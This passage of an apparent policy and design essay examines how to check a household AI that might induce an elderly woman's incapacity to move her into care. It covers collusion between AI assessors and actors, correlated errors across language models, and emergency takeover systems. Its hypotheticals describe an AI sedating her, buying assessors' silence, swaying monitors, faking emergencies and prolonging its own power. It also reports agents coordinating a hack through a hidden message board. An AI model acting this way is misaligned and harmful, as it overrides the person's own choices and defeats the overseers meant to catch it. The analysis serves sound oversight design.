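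A neutral office could therefore draw Ruth's assessor at random from a large pool. The drawback is that a stranger cannot tell how Ruth has changed over the past year. If the assessors are AIs, the pool also has to contain different models. If every assessor is a copy of one model, that model deals with household AIs in thousands of homes, and its relationship with them continues whichever copy the office draws.

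### When both systems gain from the move

A reward of 5 points works only because the assessor needs a side payment to make silence worthwhile. Suppose the developer trained the assessor on the same welfare score as the household AI, so that Ruth's move is worth 10 points to each of them. The assessor now loses 10 points by reporting the sedative, even if the AI offers it nothing. Making side payments more difficult has no effect because there are none, and an investigator would find no evidence of a deal.

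The designer could raise the reward above 10 points, or above 100 for the broader authority. But the reward must be something the assessor values. A system that pursued only Ruth's welfare score would not give up 10 points of that score for a reward it had no use for. Even if the reward worked, the designer would be rewarding the assessor for acting against a goal that the developer did not have to give it.

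It makes more sense to score the assessor only on the accuracy of its findings, not on where Ruth lives. This removes the shared goal that the designer knows about, but the two systems could still share another without the designer's knowledge, such as a general preference for keeping people safe that both acquired in training.

### Dividing the supervision

*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) presents an economic model in which regulators serve their own interests and may make deals with the firm they are supposed to control. The paper shows that splitting the tasks and means of monitoring among several regulators can limit the harm each can do. Under certain assumptions about the deals, competition between the regulators also makes collusion easier to prevent.

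In Ruth's case, one assessor could check her medicines while another interviewed her and her daughter. An assessor that had seen only half the evidence could not guarantee that the sedative would stay secret, so its silence would be less useful to the AI.

Suppose both assessors nevertheless find out about the sedative. If either can stop the move, the AI has to silence both. It must split the 5 points that survive the transfer between them, so a reward of 2.5 points each is enough to keep them honest. If the move stops only when both object, the AI needs to silence only one and can offer that assessor all 5 points, so each reward has to be 5 points.

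Dividing assessment among several assessors also has drawbacks. In *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators*, Martimort (1999) finds that having two regulators instead of one leaves the firm with less profit from its private information but also makes the use of resources less efficient. In care, the comparable loss would be that some people who lack capacity and ought to move stay in dangerous homes because one assessor objected. Division also offers little protection if all the assessors gain from the move, because the AI does not have to silence any of them.

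### An advocate for Ruth's capacity

A party that gains when Ruth keeps her right to decide would not share the household AI's goal. Mathias Dewatripont and Tirole argue in *Advocates* (1999) that two partisans can be cheaper to motivate than one impartial investigator, which is a reason to appoint such a party even when nobody is colluding.

Suppose a court has to decide whether Ruth has capacity. Searching for evidence that she has it takes 1 point of effort, and so does searching for evidence that she lacks it. Each search has a 30% chance of finding strong evidence. If only one search does, the court decides for that side. If both or neither do, the court postpones the decision. The court cannot see how hard anyone searched, so it can pay only according to the outcome.

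An impartial investigator should be paid only if the court reaches a decision, because a fee for postponement would reward doing nothing. Searching for evidence on one side gives a 30% chance of a decision. Searching both sides gives 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, because strong evidence on one side sometimes cancels strong evidence on the other. The second search costs the investigator 1 point and adds 12 percentage points to the chance of a decision, so the fee must be at least 1/0.12, or about 8.3 points, to make it worthwhile. The court then pays an average of 3.5 points for two searches that cost 2.

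With two advocates, each searches one side and earns a fee only if that side wins, which happens 21% of the time. A fee of 1/0.21, about 4.8 points, covers the effort, and the court pays 2 points in total on average. If each search had at least a 50% chance of success, no fee of this kind would give an impartial investigator a reason to search both sides, because the extra search would not make a decision more likely.

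If the impartial investigator finds strong evidence on both sides, it could also earn the fee by hiding the evidence for one of them. An advocate will hide unwelcome evidence too, but the opposing advocate is looking for it. *Partisan Advocates* extends the model to contracts that pay for the information itself and again finds that partisans cost less to hire than impartial agents.

Ruth's advocate would argue that she has capacity. The household AI gains from the opposite finding, so it already has a reason to supply the evidence against her capacity. A shared goal between the assessor and the actor is less dangerous with an advocate who does not share it, because they would have to bribe the advocate to stay silent. An advocate with a winning case would lose 4.8 points by staying silent, while the AI could get up to 5 points to the advocate, so the advocate's fee should be slightly more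 than 5 points.

The advocate must also get a chance to object while the finding can still be changed. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, consider regulators who may identify with the industry they control. A public hearing gives advocacy groups a chance to change a proposed rule, and how much this helps depends on how effective the groups are as watchdogs. Ruth's advocate should likewise see the assessor's draft finding, and the evidence behind it, before the authoriser does.

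The most serious drawback is that a good advocate will sometimes win when Ruth lacks capacity. Her refusal would then bind everyone, and she might stay in a house where she cannot remember to turn off the gas. An advocate who knew about the gas would have a reason not to mention it. The court can tolerate this only if the other side is likely to bring it up. Hearings with an advocate also take longer and cost more.

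The advocate also has to argue for more than capacity. If the AI has sedated Ruth, an argument that she can decide today will rightly fail. The advocate should also win if the evidence shows that her incapacity is temporary or that the AI caused it. The Mental Capacity Act already gives some people an independent advocate, mainly those with no family or friends to consult. That advocate represents the person's wishes and interests more generally, and has no duty to argue for capacity.

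### Can designers prevent collusion between AI systems?

The engineer Eric Drexler argues that designers can prevent collusion, even between systems far more capable than people. He made the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and repeated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). He does not assume that the systems are trustworthy. He lists conditions that make collusion easy and opposite conditions that make it fragile, and points out that designers can choose which conditions to create. The table applies his list to Ruth.

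| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | What it would mean for Ruth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few parties | Many parties | Several assessors and an advocate |
| Success even if some refuse to join | Failure if anyone refuses | Any one of them can stop the move |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | The assessor gains from accuracy and the advocate from findings of capacity |
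| Free communication | Few, limited channels | The household AI cannot contact the assessor |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions, hard to observe | A new assessor, with no record of how others treated the same AI |
| Everyone knows the circumstances | Nobody has the full picture | The AI does not know who else is assessing Ruth |

Drexler adds that most of the conditions in the middle column are useful anyway. A designer who wants good answers will ask several different systems for proposals and several others for criticism, and any one critic may expose a deception. Using a fixed model for a series of separate problems also gives more stable results and prevents the model from building a relationship over time.

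Critics reply that capable systems will find a way around such arrangements if they can all do better by cooperating. The systems need only an outcome that each prefers over conflict, not identical goals. They may not need to communicate either. If the assessor and the household AI can each predict how the other reasons, each can help the other and justifiably expect help in return. Humans could not take part in this cooperation, because they cannot predict the systems well enough, and the systems would have no reason to include them. Some critics also object to building AI systems to catch each other's lies, since a system good at this must be good at reasoning about deception.

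Drexler answers that rejecting a promising approach requires something like a theorem, not just general remarks about clever systems. Large conspiracies are difficult even for people because somebody defects, and he thinks deliberate diversity can "almost guarantee" that AI systems fail to align with one another.

Drexler is right that collusion does not follow from intelligence alone. Two systems with opposed goals may have nothing to offer each other, and the critics have not shown that systems with very different designs could predict each other. But "almost guarantee" is a strong claim to make without experiments. Drexler's argument is most convincing for a large group of different systems that answer separate questions. A single assessor that deals with the same household AI every few months meets hardly any of his conditions, and adding a second copy of the assessor would barely help.

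Limits on communication are also harder to achieve than to specify. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026. It describes OpenAI agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack. The agents were meant to be isolated from one another, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). The incident is a reason not to rely on a barrier between assessor and actor as Ruth's only protection. It is not evidence that an assessor would collude with an actor it was judging, because those agents were all pursuing the attack together.

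An assessor can also side with an actor without colluding. The investigators used AI models similar to the agents to analyse what had happened, and The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed these models. If the household AI's explanation for a sedative similarly persuaded Ruth's assessor, the assessor could approve the sedative without a payment or a shared goal.

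## Shared training and shared mistakes

Two assessors can both be wrong about Ruth even if neither gains from the move and they have never exchanged a message. If both learned from medical records in which doctors questioned an older person's capacity mainly after she had refused something, each may treat Ruth's refusal as a sign that she lacks capacity. This is correlated error, the tendency of two assessors to be wrong about the same cases without coordinating. Cutting off communication and removing a common goal make collusion harder but do not prevent correlated error.

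### What two assessors may have in common

The obvious precaution is to get the two assessors from different developers. The table shows what this would remove.

| What the assessors share | How it could lead both to a false finding about Ruth | Does a different developer remove it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training data | Both learned from texts that treat refusing care as a sign of confusion | Mostly not, because developers use much of the same public text |
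| Base model, the general model that a developer adapts to a task | Both have the same trouble following her slow, roundabout answers | Yes, unless both developers adapted the same one |
| Raters, the people whose judgements of answers guide training | The raters preferred cautious advice, so both lean towards the facility | Partly, because companies may hire similar people and give them similar guidelines |
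| An instruction to promote her welfare | Both take her acceptance of the risk of a fall as a failure to understand it | Not if whoever set up the check gives both the same instruction |
| The case file | It leaves out that she took a sedative an hour before the interview | No |

AI products with unrelated names can share a base model. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

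A better model may not help much if the case file is misleading. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports experiments in which mistakes earlier in a conversation misled even models that were confident without them, and a model's accuracy without such mistakes poorly predicted its accuracy with them. If a misleading diary has the same effect, two excellent assessors could both reach the wrong conclusion from the household AI's account of Ruth's week.

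### What correlation does to a second opinion

Let *f* be each assessor's chance of a false finding about a person who has capacity. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both assessors are always wrong about the same people. The chance that both make a false finding is:

*f*² + *r* × *f* × (1 − *f*)

If *f* is 5% and the errors are independent, both assessors wrongly find that 0.25% of people with capacity lack it, or one in 400. If *r* is 0.6, the figure is about 3.1%, or one in 32. Once one assessor has wrongly found that Ruth lacks capacity, the other has a 62% chance of doing the same. A second opinion therefore removes only 38% of the false findings, compared with 95% if the errors were independent.

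In the payoff example, however, correlation doesn't change the AI's incentive to sedate Ruth. Two good assessors who had to agree made a false finding 4% of the time, assuming their errors were independent. With *r* at 0.6, that rises to about 14%. But they also agree more often that she lacks capacity when she really does. The two changes cancel out, so the AI still gains 1.1 points by interfering.

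The incentive does change if the correlated systems are meant to detect induced incapacity. Suppose two detectors each catch half of the cases. If they miss cases independently, at least one of them catches 75%, just above the 71% at which the AI stops gaining from sedating Ruth. If *r* is 0.6, they catch only 60% between them, and the AI gains 0.4 points by interfering. With these detectors, the AI gains from interfering if the correlation is above about 0.14.

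### Programs that failed on the same inputs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voting system accepts the majority's output. The method assumes that separately written programs fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson (1986) tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

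Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss their work. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99% of the time.

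Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, this would have happened on about 126 tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once. Programs from both universities shared some of the same faults, so those faults did not come from one teacher or one local habit.

Some of the shared faults were misunderstandings. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles. This works in theory but can fail in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line.

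Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another of their explanations is that testing removes individual slips and leaves the misconceptions that many people share. Similarly, if every developer of an AI assessor tests it on similar cases before selling it, the remaining mistakes may be the ones that all the tests missed.

The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing the work. The original paper claimed only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies. In a later analysis of the faults, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the programmers'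 working environment would do little to reduce shared failures.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 language models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. In the smaller group, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The 60% figure is not the *r* in the formula, because it leaves out how often both models are wrong and would always be 100% for a yes-or-no question such as whether Ruth has capacity.

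In another part of the study, closer to an assessor's work, twenty models rated how well job applicants suited a position, and the researchers compared the ratings with a human's. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of about 0.65. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, between 0.74 and 0.82, for the forecasting errors of three companies' models. Both results probably overstate the problem, because if the human's rating was odd or the event was a surprise, every model counts as wrong in the same direction.

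More capable models generally agree more in their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for whether the models shared a company or design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They compared only models from different developers, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

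Goel and colleagues also found that models acting as judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes similar to their own, even when the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the judged model. An assessor that resembled the household AI might therefore accept its account of Ruth too readily.

Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two AI responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time on a general test, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 on that test and 0.60 on a safety test. For five smaller open-weight models, the correlations were only 0.20 and 0.29. The 0.6 in Ruth's example is therefore realistic for strong models, although nobody has measured the correlation for judgements of capacity.

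Two other studies compared models from the same developer and from different developers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence followed from another. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) compared 15 models' answers to exam questions.

| Study and task | Error correlation, same developer | Error correlation, different developers |
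| --- | --- | --- |
| Hossain and colleagues, choosing the better response | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Kohli, comparing sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Switching developers reduced the correlation between models' errors slightly at best. But a different model is still much better than a second copy of the same one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested models on rough numerical estimates, the error correlation was 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between answers from different models.

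The correlation between two models can also vary greatly from task to task. Kohli's most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model on 62 other tasks. Those were the two best models in that comparison, and the weaker ones had an average correlation of 0.90, so more capable models don't always share more mistakes.

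### Why the overlap is hard to remove

Some of the correlation arises because certain questions are hard for every strong model. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the average correlation among six leading models fell from 0.47 to 0.28 on the general test and from 0.42 to 0.19 on the safety test. Shared mistakes on hard cases would still matter for Ruth, because she would lose her home whether or not difficulty was the cause, and people near the cut-off are the ones who need a second opinion.

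It is unclear how much using the same raters contributes to shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues found a stronger trend towards similar mistakes in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests this later stage of training matters. But when Hossain and colleagues trained three small models further on people's preferences, the correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That training was very brief, so we can infer little from it about what large companies do.

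A leading model and a weaker one make more independent errors than two leading models do. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of such mixed pairs had a correlation of only 0.07 on the general test. At the study's error rates, a leading model and an open-weight one would both be wrong in under 4% of cases, compared with about 5% for two leading models, even though the open-weight model alone is wrong a third of the time. But if both models had to agree, an assessor that weak would also block many moves that should go ahead.

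Adding more models and taking a vote is often disappointing. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong tended to give the same wrong answer and could outvote the correct ones. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed on an answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

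### Three models and 234 capacity cases

The Turkish guardianship study by Aydogan and colleagues is the closest available test of correlated error in capacity assessment, because models from three companies assessed the same 234 case summaries. The models had to choose one of five legal outcomes for each case. Courts had referred the cases to one hospital between 2018 and 2024.

Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the hospital's medical board in 86.3% of cases (kappa 0.73), ChatGPT-5.2 in 82.5% (kappa 0.64) and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 79.5% (kappa 0.60). The numbers of misses below come from the study's percentages for each outcome.

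| Board's recommendation | Cases | Missed by ChatGPT | Missed by Gemini | Missed by Claude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full guardianship because of mental illness or disability | 154 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Guardianship at the person's own request, because of old age, disability or serious illness | 27 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| A legal adviser | 18 | 15 | 4 | 15 |
| Guardianship because of addiction or reckless spending | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
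| No guardianship | 34 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 234 | 41 | 32 | 48 |

The models did worst on guardianship at the person's own request, which falls under Article 408 of the Turkish Civil Code. ChatGPT and Gemini each matched the board in 29.6% of these cases and Claude in 22.2%.

The study does not report whether the models missed the same people. It found no significant difference in their error rates, but two models can have the same error rate and miss entirely different cases. The table still implies a minimum overlap. ChatGPT missed 19 of the 27 Article 408 cases and Claude missed 21, so they missed at least 13 in common. By the same reasoning, they missed at least 12 of the 18 legal adviser cases in common.

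ChatGPT and Claude therefore shared at least 25 misses, whereas about eight would be expected if their errors were independent. Depending on the true overlap, their error correlation was between 0.46 and 0.85. Gemini's minimum correlation with each of the others was lower, at just over 0.2. All three models missed at least five of the Article 408 cases.

Most of these errors are not false findings in the strict sense, because the board had recommended some form of protection. The closest equivalent is the errors among the 34 people for whom the board recommended no guardianship. The models wrongly recommended some measure for three, two and one of them, an average error rate of 6%. These numbers are too small to show whether the errors were correlated. The board may also have been wrong in some cases, so a model that disagreed with it was not necessarily mistaken.

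The Article 408 cases show how models given the same file can make the same error. This kind of guardianship requires a request from the person. The models received the text of the law, but the summaries did not include whether the person had made a request, because the courts' files did not record this systematically. A model from a fourth company would have lacked the same information. All three models usually recommended full guardianship instead, which does not require a request.

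Aydogan and colleagues think the missing information is only part of the explanation, and that the models also paid too much attention to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. Researchers could separate the two causes by adding the missing fact to those of the 27 summaries for which they can still establish it, then running the models again.

The legal adviser cases show that a different model can sometimes help even with the same file. Gemini got 14 of the 18 right, while ChatGPT and Claude got three each. But asking the same model again would have helped little, since the models repeated 94% to 97% of their answers a month later.

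The study's safeguards would also have missed many shared errors. Two experts reviewed any case on which the models disagreed, so a mistake that all three made did not trigger this review. A separate check looked for outputs that recommended full guardianship without a clear reason or neglected less restrictive options. It flagged only four of 702 outputs. If Ruth's case went to a human only when her two AI assessors disagreed, no human would review it when both made the same mistake.

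### Measuring independence before relying on it

A designer can test two assessors on cases with known answers and count how often both are wrong. Capacity has no gold standard, so most of the cases would have to be fairly clear ones on which experienced clinicians agree. To test for induced incapacity, researchers could record interviews with volunteers before and after they are sedated for a routine medical procedure, so that they know which interviews took place under the influence of a drug.

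Kohli's estimates of correlation became stable at about 200 cases, and Hossain and colleagues needed only 25 to 100 reliable labels for some of theirs. But their models made many mistakes, and assessors that make fewer would need longer tests. If two assessors each make false findings 5% of the time, 200 people with capacity would produce about six shared errors at a correlation of 0.6, and probably none or one if the errors were independent. A test of this size could reveal a serious problem but could not prove that there was none, because even with no shared errors in 200 cases, the true rate could be as high as 1.5%. Showing that the rate was no higher than the 0.25% expected from independence would take about 1,200 cases with no shared errors.

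For the two detectors that each catch half of the cases, the designer needs to know whether the share of cases that both miss is below 29%. If both missed the same 50 of 200 test cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 31%. With 250 shared misses in 1,000 cases, the range would narrow to between 22% and 28%, just under the 29% limit.

Chen proves that two panels of three or more assessors can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations but differ in how often every member is wrong at once. In a test of 67 models on mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate predicted by a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations. A designer using such a panel should therefore count the cases that every member gets wrong.

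The designer also needs separate results for each kind of case. Hossain and colleagues changed the correct answers in their data so that a group of judges with a known bias would fail together. The overall correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent while its majority decisions became less reliable. A low average correlation would do little to protect Ruth if both detectors missed the same sleeping pill, since the household AI could choose that pill.

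Knowing why the assessors agree would help too. Two detectors might both classify Ruth's confusion as dementia when a drug caused it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure that adjusts for each model's error rate and for how likely other models are to give the same wrong answer. If most models would have made the same mistake about Ruth, the two detectors' agreement is weak evidence that they share something other models don't. If other models would not have made it, the designer should look for a common base model or similar training.

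The designer can run the test twice to find out how many of the shared errors come from the case file. In one run, both assessors read the household AI's diary. In the other, one of them reads the pharmacist's records and notes from visitors instead. If shared errors become much rarer, the assessors should use separate sources in real cases too.

Giving models different instructions is unlikely to achieve as much on its own. Kohli found that rewording the question left the correlation almost unchanged, and that asking the models to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46. Having models do the task in different ways can help a little. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) had models translate programming tasks into formal specifications. Among pairs of wrong specifications, the share that were wrong in the same way fell from 25% to 22% on one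 set of tasks and from 10% to 6% on another when the pair used two different formal languages instead of one.

The measurements apply only to the model versions tested, so the designer has to repeat them after every update. If the overlap remains high whichever models and files the designer tries, a person should make one of the two assessments. Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as panels of models, at least when judging sentences. The clinician should learn about Ruth from sources other than the household AI's file, or the two assessments will still share that file's omissions.

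## Emergencies, when one system must both assess and act

Every extra assessor, authoriser or source of evidence takes time, and Ruth may not have it. If she is lying on the kitchen floor with a high fever, the household AI should not wait for a second opinion before getting help.

### How long a second opinion takes

In 2024/25, White British patients detained in England waited an average of 16 days for a second opinion appointed doctor, and Black or Black British detained patients waited 21 days, according to the Care Quality Commission. Patients on community treatment orders, which let people live outside hospital under conditions, waited 94 days, nine more than the year before. If these patients need a second opinion, they need it after one month, so even if the clinician asks on the first day of the order, the average assessment comes about two months late.

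The commission does not know why Black patients wait longer. The doctors do not see a patient's ethnicity when they arrange appointments, so they cannot be choosing cases by it. Of the requests, 27% were cancelled, most often because the patient had left hospital before the assessment.

A 16-day wait would be tolerable in the dispute about where Ruth should live, which is likely to last for months anyway, but it would be too long for a fever. If a design requires full separation at all times, someone will eventually die while the AI waits for a signature, so almost any workable design needs an exception for emergencies.

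### Exceptions for urgent cases

England's Mental Health Act lets the clinician in charge treat a patient before the second opinion arrives if the treatment is immediately necessary. The less serious the reason, the milder the treatment has to be. The clinician may use a treatment with irreversible effects to save the patient's life. A treatment to prevent a serious deterioration must not be irreversible, and one to relieve serious suffering or prevent violence must be neither irreversible nor hazardous.

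*The Mental Health (Conflicts of Interest) (England) Regulations 2008* normally bar all three assessors from coming from one team, but an urgency clause allows it when the assessor thinks the case is urgent enough. The assessor bound by the restriction therefore also decides whether the exception applies.

In an emergency, Florida's Baker Act lets a judge, a police officer or one of several kinds of health professional have someone held for up to 72 hours for an involuntary psychiatric examination. They must have reason to believe that the person has a mental illness and, without care, is likely to suffer or cause serious harm. When the time is up, the facility usually releases the person, continues treatment with consent or petitions for a longer placement.

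People have misused this power. In 2022 a federal jury found that a Miami-Dade County school police officer had sent Susan Khoury for an examination without a reasonable basis. She had been lawfully filming him. A commission of the Florida Supreme Court had already warned in 1999 that nursing homes and other facilities could abuse the state's involuntary placement process for money or convenience.

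All these exceptions temporarily recombine some of the separated powers. Suppose the designer of Ruth's household AI puts every protection in place for the ordinary procedure, but lets the AI move her to the facility at once in an emergency and explain afterwards. If interference raises the chance of an emergency as much as it raised the chance of incapacity in the payoff example, the AI's expected gain is again 2.5 points, as with a perfect assessor and no other protection. The authoriser, the advocate and the substitute decision-maker no longer reduce the gain, because none of them has a say until Ruth has been moved.

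The exception also gives an AI a reason to wait until a mild infection becomes severe before responding, because only a severe one gives it emergency power. If nobody checks its claims, it can also report an emergency that does not exist.

### A plane that lands itself

Some machines already detect that a human may be incapacitated and take control without asking anyone else. One is Garmin's Autoland, a system for small aircraft. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety notice *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024) lists its triggers. Anyone on board can press a button. The system also starts by itself if the cabin loses pressure, if the plane flies unstably for a time or if the pilot does nothing for too long. In the last case, according to AOPA's *Hands Off*, the cockpit displays first show the question "Are you alert?", and the system assumes incapacity only if nobody touches a button.

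Autoland then selects an airport, flies there, broadcasts its intentions by radio, lands and brakes to a stop. It does not detect other aircraft, and it will not abandon a landing if the runway is blocked. When Autoland activates automatically, the pilot has two minutes to cancel before it takes over. After that, the pilot can take back control at any time by pressing one button.

More than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, but *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded activation in real use. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes it. On 20 December 2025, a plane with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland engaged, flew the plane to an airport near Denver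 and landed it safely.

Neither pilot was incapacitated, but the automated broadcasts announced "pilot incapacitation" because the loss of pressure had triggered a script containing those words. The system had produced a false finding in its first real emergency. The error did little harm, although the control tower had to close the airport to other traffic for a while.

The pilots could have switched Autoland off but chose to leave it on. Their company explained that they were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, that they did not know why the pressure had failed, and that Autoland's function was "binary (all-or-nothing)". King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* also quotes the company as saying that the pilots were ready to take over if anything went wrong.

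*Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* (Ryan) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration was investigating. A reader commented below the article that the crew could have descended sooner by flying towards lower ground themselves. That is one person's opinion, but it raises a fair concern that people may not use their right to take back control if they are frightened, or if doing so means giving up all of the machine's help at once.

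### Cars that stop when the driver does not respond

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers cars that steer and control their speed while a driver supervises. The car must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Above 10 km/h, it must warn a driver who looks away for five seconds, and give a stronger warning, with sound or vibration, at most three seconds later. If the driver still does not respond, the car must begin an emergency stop within another ten seconds, which is at most 18 seconds after the driver looked away.

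The car may then bring itself to a safe stop, and some models must be able to change to a slower or emergency lane first. The driver can override the assistance by braking, accelerating or turning the wheel, and can switch it off at any time. If signs of driver inattention cause the car to start more than one such stop during a trip, the manufacturer must make the assistance unavailable for the rest of the trip.

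Such stops are becoming more common. According to *Euro NCAP*, an article from the European road safety group ETSC, the 2026 safety ratings for new cars reward those that can stop safely when the driver is unresponsive. NDTV's *Tesla's Self-Driving Feature Saves Man's Life, Musk Reacts* reports that Rishi Vohra wrote in February 2026 that he had passed out on a freeway and his car had pulled over by itself. When he came to, he told the emergency workers that he did not want to leave the car there, and it drove him to hospital. This is only his account, but in it he was making the decisions again as soon as he could speak.

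The regulation acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot directly assess whether someone is mentally disengaged, so a driver who looks at the road while thinking of something else may pass. It also acknowledges that the better the assistance works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. The car can therefore cause the inattention it is supposed to detect, even though it gains nothing from a distracted driver.

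### Fighter aircraft that pull up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain and does not try to establish whether the pilot is incapacitated. According to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*, the system first prompts the pilot to avoid the ground. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright, climbs steeply and returns control. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* adds that the system acts at the last moment, whether the pilot is unconscious or just distracted, and that the pilot can override it.

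In one case, a student in an F-16 fainted during a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover, and then it levelled off. Until they watched the cockpit recording, the instructor could not tell whether the student or the automatic ground collision avoidance system had levelled the jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots since September 2014.

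The designers' first requirement was to do no harm, their second was not to interfere, and preventing collisions, the system's whole purpose, came last. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, a paper on the system, likewise gives avoiding nuisance warnings a higher priority than recovering the aircraft. One plausible reason is that pilots who fly close to the ground on purpose would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. An AI that maximised Ruth's welfare score would reverse this ranking, since leaving her alone would matter only if it raised the score.

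### Why these machines can hold both powers

A false finding matters less when the action that follows is narrow. Let *h* be the harm an action prevents if the person really cannot act, and *c* the harm it does if the person can. If *p* is the chance that the person cannot act, then acting is better on average when:

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *h*)

Suppose *h* is 100. If an unnecessary action does 1 unit of harm, as when a car stops in a quiet lane because its driver was looking at a phone, the machine should act once *p* exceeds about 1%. If an unnecessary action does 50 units of harm, the threshold rises to about 33%. A test of incapacity that is good enough for the first action can therefore be far too crude for the second.

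The pilot or driver can also take back control without anyone's permission and without passing an assessment, so a wrongful takeover can end within seconds of the person noticing it. Ruth could not undo a move so easily, especially if the system that moved her also had to assess her as well enough to go home.

None of the three machines has a general welfare score to raise. Flying for longer does not advance any goal of Autoland, and a pilot's fainting does not advance any goal of Auto GCAS. Because the human's incapacity does not further the machine's goals, there is no control incentive on it. A developer could create one by training a car to maximise its time in control, which would make the same emergency stop harder to trust.

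Pilots also rarely object to the outcome these systems are designed to produce, since almost all pilots want to avoid a crash. But Ruth has considered the facility and refused it, so an emergency power to move her there would override her decision.

### What the household AI may do in an emergency

Events that other people can check later, such as smoke, a fall or a failure to answer, should trigger the AI's emergency power. Like the car and the plane, the AI should try to get a response from Ruth first. If she does not answer, it can call an ambulance, unlock the door, turn off the gas and give the crew a list of her medicines. These steps leave her free to choose differently when she recovers, and they require no finding about her capacity to decide where to live. The crew can assess her capacity to accept or refuse treatment when they arrive, so the AI acts alone for minutes instead of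 days.

Ruth may answer the AI and still lack capacity. She might say she is fine while feverish and confused, just as a pilot short of oxygen might press the button that turns Autoland off. In that case, the AI could ask her daughter or an on-call nurse to look in. This intrudes on her privacy, but much less than treating her as incapable, and the visitor can leave if she is fine.

The power also needs a fixed expiry that the AI cannot extend. Suppose Ruth has to stay somewhere else for a few days because of a fire, and a permanent move would earn the AI 10 points, spread evenly over two years. A 72-hour stay would then earn it about 0.04 points, far less than the 1 point it loses by interfering. If the AI could keep renewing the stay, it could again earn the full 10 points. When the time runs out, Ruth should go home unless someone other than the AI has lawfully decided otherwise.

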